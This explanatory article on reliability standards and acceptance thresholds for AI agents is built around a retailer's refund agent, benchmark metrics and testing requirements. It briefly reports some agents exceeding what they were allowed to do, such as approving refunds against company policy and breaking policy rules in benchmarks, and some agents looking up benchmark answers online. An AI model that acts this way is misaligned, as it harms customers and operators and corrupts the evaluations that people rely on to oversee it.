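# Reliability standards for AI systems: their effect on deployment and how to set safety thresholds

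## What reliability means and what an acceptance threshold decides

A reliability standard for an AI system is a rule about how dependably the system must work before someone may release it or put it to a particular use. Aviation, nuclear power and railway signalling have had such rules for decades, but those for AI are newer and much less settled. Developers and regulators each write some of them, and companies that buy AI systems often set their own. People disagree about whether requiring more reliability delays the use of AI, and about how to choose the required level.

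Much of the recent argument concerns AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that can take actions as well as answer questions. An agent uses other software, known as tools, to look up a record, change a booking or pay out money. If it makes a wrong payment, the user can't just ignore the mistake, as they could with a chatbot's wrong answer, because the money has already left the account.

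### The basic terms, and a refund agent to try them on

Reliability is the probability that a system does what it is meant to do, without unacceptable side effects, over stated uses and conditions. This is close to the textbook engineering definition, which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* before explaining why it fits AI agents badly. That definition works only if someone has already settled what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face, and under what conditions. Nobody has fully settled these for an agent that may meet any web page and any request, so Rabanser and colleagues measure behaviour instead, using twelve separate metrics. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, are more hopeful about the old methods. They think a reliability claim about an AI system can be meaningful if it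 comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence.

For example, an online retailer might use an agent for customer service. The agent chats with customers, reads their order records and uses a tool to pay refunds. Under the retailer's written policy, it must confirm the customer's identity, check that the order qualifies, get a clear yes from the customer before changing anything, and send any refund above $500 to a human supervisor. Researchers have tested agents in this kind of set-up since at least *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which gave them a shop's database, a set of tools, a policy document and a simulated customer. Digital Today relays an account from Suja Viswesan, a cybersecurity executive at IBM, of a real customer-service agent that approved refunds on its own against the company's policy.

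A **failure** is an outcome or action that the requirement rules out, including a correct result reached by a forbidden action. Suppose the agent pays the right refund to the right person but skips the identity check. Although no money is lost, Rabanser and colleagues would still record a violation, because a stranger who guesses an order number could get someone else's refund the same way. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring in τ-bench would miss some failures of this sort, because it compares the final database with the correct one, so a return that the customer never confirmed can still pass.

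A customer's satisfaction is also weak evidence that an agent did its job correctly. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) describe a trial in which a simulated customer asked about a missing parcel. The agent found the right support ticket, read out its status, and was thanked. The trial counted as a failure because the agent never put the ticket on hold, as the shop's policy required. Of nearly 80,000 failed trials in the same paper, 81% ended with a tidy closing message after the agent had called at least one tool that changes records, so a check for only those two signs would have passed them.

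Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when the agent stops and hands the case to a person because it lacks a sound basis for going on. This seems right, but a usable requirement also caps how often the agent may hand over. Without a cap, an agent could meet the requirement by handing over every request, which means it would never pay a wrong refund but would be of no use to the retailer.

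**Severity** is how much harm a failure does. Rabanser and colleagues compare two imaginary file-management agents that both succeed on 80% of tasks, but one occasionally misnames a folder while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. Success rates don't capture this difference, so Pan and colleagues measure risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. Suppose one agent for the retailer fails on a tenth of requests, and each failure takes $5 of staff time to fix, while another fails on a hundredth and wrongly pays out $400 each time. Failures cost an average of 50 cents per request with the first agent and $4 with the second, so the agent that fails less often costs eight times as much in failures. An average can still hide a few catastrophic failures, so Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety score out of their overall reliability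 score.

The **operating envelope** is the set of users, tasks, tools and conditions for which someone makes a reliability claim. In tests by Li and colleagues, the model Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 69% of attempts at retail tasks and 8% of attempts at car-insurance tasks. An insurer could therefore learn almost nothing from a retailer's good experience. Envelopes also go out of date, so Pan and colleagues want the affected parts retested whenever the model, the prompt, the policy or a tool changes.

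### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

**Capability** is what a system can do at its best or on average, which is what most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) measure. Repeating a task can show how capability differs from reliability. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the refund agent may approve one request and refuse an identical one.

Researchers use two measures for this. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k suits programming, where a developer can generate five versions of a function, test each, and keep one that works. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k because a customer service system gets only one attempt with each customer, and the company needs all of those attempts to succeed.

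Suppose the refund agent succeeds on 90% of attempts, each independent of the others. Over five attempts:

- pass@5 = 1 − 0.1⁵ = 0.99999, or 99.999%
- pass^5 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, or 59%

It is the same agent in both lines. Over twenty attempts, pass^20 drops to 12%.

In practice testers estimate these figures from repeated runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimate of pass^k is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

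which is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an agent that approves a refund on three of five identical requests. If approval was the right answer, five runs make ten possible pairs. Three pairs contain two correct decisions, so pass^2 is 30%. Only one pair contains two wrong ones, so pass@2 is 90%.

Real agents also show a wide gap between the two measures, though the independent-attempts sum describes them poorly. Li and colleagues, a group from Microsoft and several universities, ran each model twenty times on each of 507 business tasks such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. Three of their models show the pattern:

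| Model | Average success | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | In some runs | In none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |

If every attempt by Claude Opus 5 had been an independent draw with a 66.5% chance of success, the expected number of tasks solved in all twenty attempts would be well below one. The actual number was 241, because the model nearly always gets some tasks right and nearly always gets others wrong. So the 59% above illustrates the arithmetic but is a poor forecast for any particular agent.

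Failures are easier for a buyer to manage when they cluster on the same tasks. A retailer that knows which requests an agent always gets wrong can send those to staff, but it can't do much about a request the agent gets right 13 times in 20. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average success rate, but Claude Opus 5 gave mixed results on 160 tasks and GPT-5.4 on 334. GPT-6 Astra had a lower average than GPT-5.4, yet the number of tasks it solved on every run was higher by more than 100. A buyer comparing averages would pick GPT-5.4, but one who needed the same answer every day might well pick GPT-6 Astra.

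Rabanser and colleagues found that across fifteen models released over two years, reliability scores improved only slightly, while accuracy improved a good deal more. They grant that a capable enough agent would also be reliable, since one that always succeeds is consistent by definition, but they argue that agents on realistic tasks are far from always succeeding. The exact size of the lag is uncertain because the study used two benchmarks, one of which had to be cut to 26 tasks after errors were found in the rest. The table above supports the narrower claim that average success and repeatability can rank the same models differently.

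### The two ways a threshold can be wrong

An **acceptance threshold** is the level of reliability or risk that a system must meet before anyone may put it to a given use. The threshold depends on the use, so the same agent can pass for one job and fail for another. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working alone. The retailer could let such an agent draft refunds for a clerk to approve, but require much higher reliability before letting it issue refunds unsupervised.

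The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the number. "90% reliable" might mean that nine attempts in ten succeed. It might also mean a 90% chance that five attempts in a row all succeed, which requires a success rate of about 97.9% on each attempt if the attempts are independent. For twenty in a row, the required rate is about 99.5%.

Wherever the threshold is set, it can lead to two kinds of error. If it is too low, it lets harmful systems through. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He relied on this and bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, and a Canadian tribunal later ordered the airline to pay damages. A threshold that is too high withholds systems that would have done good. If the retailer shelves an agent that would have handled most refunds correctly in two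 minutes, its customers wait on hold for a human, and some give up on money the shop owes them.

Customers seem to mind both errors. Tangermann (2026), in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI*, reports a poll of 1,001 American adults in which 25.9% named a bot that doesn't understand them as their worst customer-service problem, and 22.8% named long hold times. The agent's mistakes are easier to notice, because a customer it wrongly refuses can complain about it, while a customer stuck on hold doesn't know that a better system exists but hasn't been deployed.

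Raising the threshold means accepting fewer bad systems but rejecting more good ones. Better tests can reduce both errors because they distinguish good systems from bad ones more accurately. For a given test, the choice of threshold depends on how bad each error is, and decision theory has a formula for calculating the threshold from this.

### Three questions about delay

**Release** is the developer's decision to make a system available. **Deployment** is the use of the released system in real work, which also depends on buyers, insurers and regulators. A buyer can end a deployment without the developer withdrawing the product. For example, Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, reports that the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap suspended its customer-service agent after it wrongly confirmed to a customer that a subscription price would more than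 double.

Arguments about whether standards "slow down AI" often run together three questions:

- Does a standard delay release?
- Does it delay widespread use?
- Is the delay worth it?

Suppose the firm that makes the refund agent delays its release by four months to raise its success rate from 90% to 98%. The later release would bring earlier widespread use if most retailers would have kept the 90% agent in a small trial for a year but would trust the 98% agent with real customers straight away. If they would have bought the 90% agent on day one, the delay would postpone adoption too. Even then, the delay may be worthwhile, depending on how much harm wrong refunds would have done in those four months and how much benefit faster service would have brought. We can measure the delay in release from dates alone, but we need evidence of how buyers behave to estimate the effect on adoption, and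 we have to weigh harms and benefits that adoption figures don't measure to decide whether the delay was worthwhile.

Some people argue that reliability standards hold back useful technology, because extra testing delays its benefits and a threshold set with rare disasters in mind can block a system that is already better than what people have now. Coding assistants support this view, since they spread widely while still making many mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues attribute their spread despite these mistakes to programmers checking the output before it takes effect.

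Others think unreliability is what holds AI back. Rabanser and colleagues call reliability "a hard prerequisite for deployment" of agents that work unattended. They also cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common worry about AI. Klarna, a payments company that had relied heavily on AI for customer service, is often cited as an example. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that too much attention to cost had produced "lower quality" and promised to invest in human support, although a spokesperson insisted that the company was still "very much" AI-first (Fortune, 2025).

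The poll that Tangermann reports partly supports each side. Only 13.6% of respondents currently trusted an AI with complex service requests, which suggests that poor reliability is putting people off. But 85% said they would be at least somewhat likely to embrace an automated system that resolved their issue nine times in ten, and Rabanser and colleagues would not leave an agent with roughly that success rate unattended. Poll answers are weak evidence of what people will do, and Parloa, which commissioned this poll, sells customer-service agents. Respondents may also have assumed that a failed call would end in a transfer to a human, while the retailer has to worry about it ending in a $400 refund to the wrong person.

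## How reliability requirements are written for general-purpose models

Whether a system that works nine times in ten is acceptable depends on its job. A general-purpose language model has no particular job, which makes a reliability requirement hard to write. A car's brakes have a single function, and engineers know the speeds, loads and road surfaces the brakes will meet, so they can state the distance within which the car must stop. The model behind the retailer's refund agent might also draft wedding speeches and check contracts for other people, and its developer can't list everything users will ask of it.

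By itself, "99% reliable" lacks the definition of failure, the operating envelope and the evidence that Pan and colleagues require of any reliability claim. A vendor could truthfully use the phrase because the agent replied to 99% of messages, or because it chose the right amount in 99% of some easy test cases. The retailer couldn't learn from either fact how often the agent pays the wrong person.

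A requirement also needs a unit for counting failures. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but an agent's failures could be counted per request, per tool call or per hour of work. The choice of unit can change which system looks more reliable. Pan and colleagues report that between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo's driverless test cars in California dropped out of autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times. But Waymo's cars had driven much further, and Zoox's rate per thousand miles was seven times as high.

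### Where an agent can fail

Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels, which run from the parts inside a system to the organisation around it. Each level could produce a bad refund:

| Level | How the refund agent could fail | A possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Technical component | The model misreads an order date, or a search returns last year's refund policy | Check the source and date of each document |
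| Operational loop | The payment tool times out, the agent tries again, and the customer gets the money twice | Limit retries and make payments reversible |
| Agentic conduct | The agent pays without checking the customer's identity | Block payment until the check has passed |
| Network and governance | One agent summarises the chat for another and leaves out that the customer never agreed | Check each payment against the original authorisation |

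A requirement that lists only wrong answers would cover little beyond the top row and could miss failures that no single part seems to have caused. Pan and colleagues give an example in which each part does roughly what it was built to do: a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer as a failure if the model reached it through invalid reasoning. A retailer would struggle to apply this rule because, as they warn, a model may make up its written reasoning after reaching the answer. Rules against actions that appear in a log, such as a payment made without a prior identity check, are easier to apply.

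### Four dimensions and their formulas

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car-making and other industries judge dependability, and found the same four concerns under different names. They call these concerns consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measure each with formulas that give a score between 0 and 1.

Consistency is about whether an agent behaves the same way when someone repeats a task. If the agent succeeds on a share *p* of its runs at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

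$$(2p-1)^2$$

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of one quarter when the agent passes half the time. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives the square above. An agent that approves a valid refund on all five attempts scores 1, while one that approves it on four scores 0.36 and one that approves it on three scores 0.04.

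An agent that fails every time also scores 1, since it is perfectly consistent.

The team's first published formula overestimated the variance. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, it gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, so the agent with four successes in five would have scored 0 instead of 0.36. A company whose contract required "outcome consistency of at least 0.8" would have found that requirement much easier to meet after the team corrected the formula, so a requirement should include the formula as well as the number.

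Robustness is about what happens when conditions change. The researchers made tools fail at random, renamed data fields, and reworded the instructions. Prompt robustness, the measure for rewording, is

$$\min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy on reworded instructions}}{\text{accuracy on the originals}},\ 1\right)$$

An agent that succeeds on 80% of the original requests and 68% of the reworded ones scores 0.85, the second rate divided by the first. The reworded requests contained typos and abbreviations like those of ordinary customers. This matters to the retailer because a customer who types "pls refund, box was smashed" is owed the same decision as one who writes in full sentences.

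Predictability is about whether anyone can tell in advance which tasks will go wrong. After each task the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100%, and compared the answer with the result. They used the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, turned round so that higher is better:

$$1-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Here *T* is the number of tasks, *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that states 90% confidence scores 0.99 on a task if it succeeds and 0.19 if it fails.

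The Brier-based score mixes calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the success rate, so tasks with 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time. Discrimination means that the agent is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that succeeds on 80% of requests and states 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help the retailer choose which requests to check. It would still score 0.84.

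GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, had an accuracy of 79.5% and a Brier-based score of 0.844 on τ-bench's airline tasks, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. It would have earned almost the same score, 0.837, by stating 79.5% confidence every time. A buyer who wants an agent to flag its own likely mistakes should therefore ask for the discrimination figure separately.

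The safety score follows the usual definition of risk:

$$1-P(\text{violation})\times E(\text{severity}\mid\text{violation})$$

A violation is a breach of a rule in the agent's instructions, with a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of cases, with an average severity of 0.6, so it scored 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.962.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score, which averages the other three dimensions, because including it could hide violations. GPT-5.5's overall reliability was 0.89, and adding safety to the average would have raised this to 0.90, even though the agent broke a rule in about one in sixteen cases. The safety score itself can also hide a disaster, since one violation of the worst kind per hundred tasks gives 0.99, the same score as four trivial ones. The researchers therefore want any fall in safety treated as a hard limit that an agent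 can't offset by doing well on something else.

### What improved over two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested fifteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They ran each model five times on the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that most people can answer with some effort but that require an AI system to browse the web, read files and reason through several steps.

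Comparing the oldest model with one of the newest shows roughly how results on the airline tasks have changed. The earlier figures come from Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Prompt robustness | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.89 |
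| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Tasks with no rule broken | 36% | 94% |
| Average severity of a violation | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Calibration and rule-following improved a lot. Claude 3 Haiku was usually confident and usually wrong, while GPT-5.5's confidence was close to its actual success rate. Outcome consistency barely changed. When agents still broke rules, the violations were nearly as serious as before, and the most common violation across all the models was a wrong charge or refund.

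The full study shows the same pattern, with some differences between the two sets of tasks. Most models handled broken tools and changed data formats well, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task. Progress was weaker on GAIA. GPT-5.5's combined consistency score was 0.61 there, compared with 0.84 on the airline tasks, because its outcomes and costs varied more, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model. Discrimination on GAIA improved little, and it worsened in some of the newest models.

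These results have limitations. Where possible, the researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in how models choose words, so the agents may be less consistent in everyday use. Another language model judged the rule violations. Some agents also found GAIA's answers online, and the team had to block the websites that hosted them.

The scores also make weak agents look better than they are. Claude 3 Haiku failed four tasks in five and still got 0.76 for outcome consistency, because failing every time counts as consistent. Its perfect prompt robustness means only that rewording did not lower an already low success rate. Since a weak agent can start with a fairly high reliability score, that score has less room to rise than accuracy does, which explains some of reliability's reported lag behind accuracy. A requirement should always combine these measures with a minimum success rate, because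 otherwise an agent that refused every refund could pass.

### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

According to Rabanser and colleagues, better models would make separate reliability rules unnecessary only if they became perfect, just as a classifier that never errs can't have a higher error rate for one group than for another. They expect agents to stay well short of perfection, because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

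The part about harder benchmarks is not very convincing. Processing refunds doesn't get harder when researchers write a harder test, so an agent with a fixed job could become nearly perfect while the best models still struggle with the hardest tasks.

High accuracy also guarantees some consistency. If an agent's average success rate over many tasks is *a*, its average outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)². That minimum is only 0.36 at 80% accuracy, but it rises to 0.96 at 99%, where a separate consistency requirement would add almost nothing.

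Accuracy doesn't limit how severe errors can be, because an emptied account and a misspelt name each count as one error. A benchmark score of 99% also covers only the conditions tested, and customers may phrase things in ways the benchmark's designers never tried. The sceptic is therefore right about consistency once an agent is very accurate on the actual job, but the requirements on severity and the operating envelope would still be needed.

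The newest models in the study date from April and May 2026. Developers have since released better ones, but these also fell short of the near-perfect range when Li and colleagues tested them on business tasks.

### Small errors in long tasks

A success rate that sounds high for a single step can be poor for a whole task. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the task. The chance of finishing correctly is

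$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right will finish about 90% of 100-step tasks. To finish 99% of them, it would need to get 99.99% of steps right. Shorter tasks fail less often at the same per-step reliability. If a refund takes six tool calls, an agent that gets 99% of calls right will complete about 94% of refunds.

This calculation assumes that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another and that the agent can't recover from errors, but either assumption can be badly wrong.

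Mistakes often cluster. Suppose an agent makes no errors on nine tasks in ten and gets a tenth of the steps wrong on the other. It still averages 99% accuracy per step, but it finishes about 90% of its 100-step tasks, because nearly all its mistakes fall on tasks that would have failed anyway.

Repairing mistakes can help an agent as much as avoiding them. If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten, its effective error rate falls to 0.1%, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. It can redo a badly worded search, but it probably can't reverse a payment that has already left the account.

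The formula can also overestimate reliability when one mistake leads to others. Rabanser and colleagues cite Bing Chat, an early Microsoft chatbot that became stranger and sometimes hostile in long conversations, until Microsoft limited their length. They list the growth of errors over long tasks among the open research questions.

Independence also matters when one agent checks another. If a second agent reviews each refund, and both agents err 1% of the time independently, a mistake gets past both only once in 10,000 refunds. But two agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. In the worst case, the reviewer would miss everything the first agent got wrong, and mistakes would still get through once in 100 refunds. Pan and colleagues therefore advise against multiplying the reliabilities of parts without evidence that the parts fail independently. It is safer to test whole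 tasks and write the requirement for those.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

Counting whole tasks doesn't account for some errors doing far more harm than others. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in air traffic control in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*. They had language models extract key details, such as the aircraft's call sign, altitude and heading, from 500 real instructions that controllers gave pilots. They then asked 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India to rate how serious each kind of error would be. Call signs, runways and altitudes got a weight of 1, radio frequencies 0.4, and the name of the controller's unit 0.2.

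They then combined the parts in two ways. In the formulas below, *w* is a part's weight, *m* is 1 if the model got it right and 0 if not, and ε is 0.00001, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

$$\text{linear}=\frac{\sum w_i m_i}{\sum w_i}\qquad\text{geometric}=\exp\left(\frac{\sum w_i\log(\epsilon+m_i)}{\sum w_i}\right)$$

The linear score is a weighted average, so correct parts can offset a serious error. The geometric score in effect multiplies the parts together, so one serious error lowers it sharply. When a model turned "descend flight level 240" into level 250, a difference of 1,000 feet, the linear score was 0.68 and the geometric score was 0.02. Confusing two control units gave a linear score of 0.92 and a geometric score of 0.39.

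Over the whole test, GPT-5.4 scored 0.737 on a standard measure that treats all the parts as equal, and 0.541 on the geometric score. Nearly all of this drop came from no longer letting easy parts make up for dangerous mistakes. The weights don't explain it, because the linear score uses the same weights and was 0.774, slightly higher than the standard measure. GPT-5.4 got every required part right in only 44% of instructions.

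Controllers' judgments support the geometric score. When Chang and colleagues had controllers rate 200 of the models' outputs, the ratings correlated at 0.68 with the geometric score and 0.44 with the standard one. Training a small open model, Qwen3-8B, with extra weight on the critical parts raised its geometric score from 0.109 to 0.686, still below its standard score of 0.772.

In another test, models read pilots' replies repeating instructions from the control tower. Some of the replies contained mistakes, and the models had to judge how dangerous each mistake was. GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Plus had been almost equal at extracting instructions, but GPT-4o mini rated the danger too low in 46% of cases and Qwen-Plus in 5%. A good result on one task was therefore weak evidence of a good result on a closely related one.

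The geometric score is useful for comparing systems, but it would make a confusing requirement. It is not a failure rate, and the size of the penalty depends on ε. Raising ε from 0.00001 to 0.01 would raise the altitude error's score from 0.02 to about 0.23. Chang and colleagues found that varying such choices left the ranking of the models mostly the same, but it would change what a threshold of "at least 0.9" means. Setting a separate limit for each serious kind of failure is a clearer way to stop good results from hiding dangerous ones.

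### Requirements for the model or for each use

A reliability requirement could apply to the model itself, however people use it, or to each use. If it applies to the model, one company does the work and every user benefits. Only the developer can retrain a model that performs badly when prompts are reworded. The draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, was mainly about capability. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (March 2026) recommends that the guidance have evaluators run each task several times and report consistency, robustness, predictability and safety alongside accuracy. A developer could do all of this without knowing who its customers are.

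The developer of a general-purpose model cannot test whether a retailer's agent follows the refund policy, because the developer has never seen the policy. It also doesn't know how much harm a mistake would do. Even gains on one technical measure of reliability may not carry over to another. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an older study in which a Stanford team tested more than 500 image-recognition models on five measures of reliability. Almost every change to how the models were trained improved only one measure. CSET concluded that a single technical specification for reliability would be a mistake, and that requirements should depend on the use.

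Image classifiers are very different from refund agents, and the same study found an exception. Training a model on a large, general dataset before training it on the specific task improved several measures together. All of today's large language models are first trained this way, so their strengths may be more closely correlated than those of the older models. But GPT-5.5's consistency differed greatly between GAIA and the airline tasks, which suggests that consistency still depends heavily on what the model is used for.

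The retailer knows its policy, its customers and the cost of a wrong refund. It can't change the model, but it can change the agent's permissions. Pan and colleagues suggest describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, while trusting the agent no more than unknown software. Restricting permissions lets the retailer meet some requirements without a better model. If the payment system refuses any refund above $500 that lacks a supervisor's approval, the limit holds even when the agent tries to exceed it.

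Other requirements leave the retailer dependent on its supplier:

| Requirement | Who can meet it |
|---|---|
| No refund above $500 without approval | The retailer, through its payment system |
| No payment before an identity check | The retailer, by locking the payment tool until the check is done |
| The same decision however the customer words the request | Mostly the developer; the retailer can test for it and choose another model |
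| A correct judgment of whether a damaged item qualifies | Both, since it takes a capable model and a clear policy |
| No change of model without notice | The developer or the vendor, by contract |

If requirements are set for each use, a thousand retailers would have to repeat much the same tests, and many could not afford them. A vendor that sells a ready-made refund agent can do most of the testing once and leave each retailer to test the agent with its own policy and systems. The law can divide the work in a similar way. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on high-risk systems, which it identifies largely by their use, and has separate rules for general-purpose models.

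### A requirement for the refund agent

Pan and colleagues recommend that engineers write a "reliability case" before they give a system more autonomy, and they fill one in for the Californian driverless cars. The retailer could use similar headings. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Heading | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Decide on refund requests under the retailer's written policy, and pay those that qualify |
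| Operating envelope | Text chats in English; orders from the past year; refunds up to $500; named versions of the model, prompt, policy and tools |
| Serious failures | Paying the wrong person or the wrong amount; paying without an identity check or a clear yes from the customer, even if the refund was due |
| Minor failures | Refusing or delaying a refund that was due; leaving a record that staff must correct |
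| Limits | Serious failures: at most 1 in 1,000 requests. Minor failures: at most 1 in 50. Transfers to staff: at most 1 in 5 |
| Testing | Whole chats, with reworded requests, payment tools that time out, and customers who press for exceptions; graders check the log of actions and the final records |
| Monitoring | Staff review a random sample of chats every week and report failures per request |
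| Expiry | After a change to any named version, the retailer repeats the tests that the change could affect |

If the retailer gets 10,000 requests a month, these limits allow 10 serious failures, 200 minor ones and 2,000 transfers. If each serious failure costs $400 and each minor one costs $5, the failures would cost up to $5,000 a month. The retailer can compare that with what it would save on staff.

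Because the limits apply to whole requests, the agent's rate of serious errors on each step must be well below 1 in 1,000. If a refund takes six tool calls and errors are independent, the agent can make a serious mistake on only about one call in 6,000. Locking the payment tool until the identity check is done removes one kind of serious failure, so only other kinds can count toward the limit.

The retailer should use fixed rules to decide when the agent transfers a case to staff, such as when an order number is missing or a customer disputes the amount, because an agent's stated confidence is a poor guide. For most of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested on the airline tasks, setting aside the cases where the model was least confident did little to improve accuracy on the rest.

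The limit on serious failures will take the most testing to check. An agent whose serious failure rate is twice the limit would still handle 499 out of 500 requests without a serious failure, so a test of a few hundred chats could easily miss the problem.

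## How much testing a reliability claim needs

A limit of one serious failure per 1,000 requests is useful to the retailer only if someone can check that the agent meets it. The simplest check is to give the agent many test requests and accept it only if it has no serious failures. A short calculation gives the number of requests needed.

### The zero-failure test

Suppose an agent fails on a share *p* of requests, and each request is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* requests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants an agent that is right at the limit to have only a small chance of passing by luck, usually 5%:

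$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p.

Allowing a 5% chance that luck makes the bound on the failure rate wrong gives a **confidence level** of 95%, which means the testing method would give a correct bound 95% of the time if the test were repeated. The probability that this particular agent meets the limit is different, because it also depends on how good the agent was likely to be before testing.

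If the agent fails during the test, the tester needs more trials to support the same claim:

| Success rate to show | Trials with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

Each extra nine of reliability requires ten times as many trials, and allowing for one failure adds 58%. The tester also has to choose the number of trials in advance. If the retailer plans 2,995 chats, sees one failure and only then extends the test to 4,742, an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has nearly an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%.

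If the developer fixes the fault, the earlier chats tested a different agent, so strictly the count of chats starts again. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without trouble can give confidence that it hasn't.

An agent that fails twice as often as the retailer allows would pass a 300-chat test 55% of the time, but it would pass the 2,995-chat test only about once in 400 attempts. However, even an agent with half the permitted failure rate would pass the longer test only 22% of the time. For that agent to pass four times in five, the retailer would need to run about 19,400 chats and allow up to 12 serious failures. A developer can avoid most of this extra testing by building an agent that fails much less often than the limit allows, but that also takes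 time.

### Applying the formula to driving

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research institute RAND, did this calculation for driverless cars. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time.

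The mileage depends heavily on the kind of harm and on the exact claim:

| Claim about the cars | Miles needed for deaths | For reported injuries | For reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if the test has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

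The second claim takes far more driving because the test has to distinguish two similar rates. The hundred cars would need about 500 years to show a 20% reduction in the death rate.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such billion-mile estimates rely on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't apply to the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the exact formula. Kalra and Paddock recommend the approximation only when a test is expected to produce more than 30 failures, and the 11-billion-mile test meets that condition, with about 99 expected deaths.

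"Driving to Safety" concludes that developers can't establish the safety of driverless cars by test-driving alone before selling them. But its table shows that a fleet could test whether the cars meet an injury requirement in about two months, if they injured nobody during the test.

### Failure rates too low to test

Some aircraft software has to meet much stricter limits. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Software that just met this requirement would fail about once every 10 billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure, or 114 years if running 10,000 copies at once.

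Engineers sometimes try to save testing time by plotting how the failure rate drops as they remove bugs and then extending the line. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. For one of them, the line reached the aviation target only after 23 bugs were removed, and finding the 23rd would have taken about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what someone should believe after a long run without failures. If an observer starts with no relevant knowledge and watches the software run for *t₀* hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

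$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After a thousand hours without failure, a system has only a 50% chance of running another thousand without failing. For the same chance of a billion hours without failure, an observer must first watch it run for a billion hours without failing. Someone who is confident of a million hours after testing for a thousand must have been almost that confident before the test.

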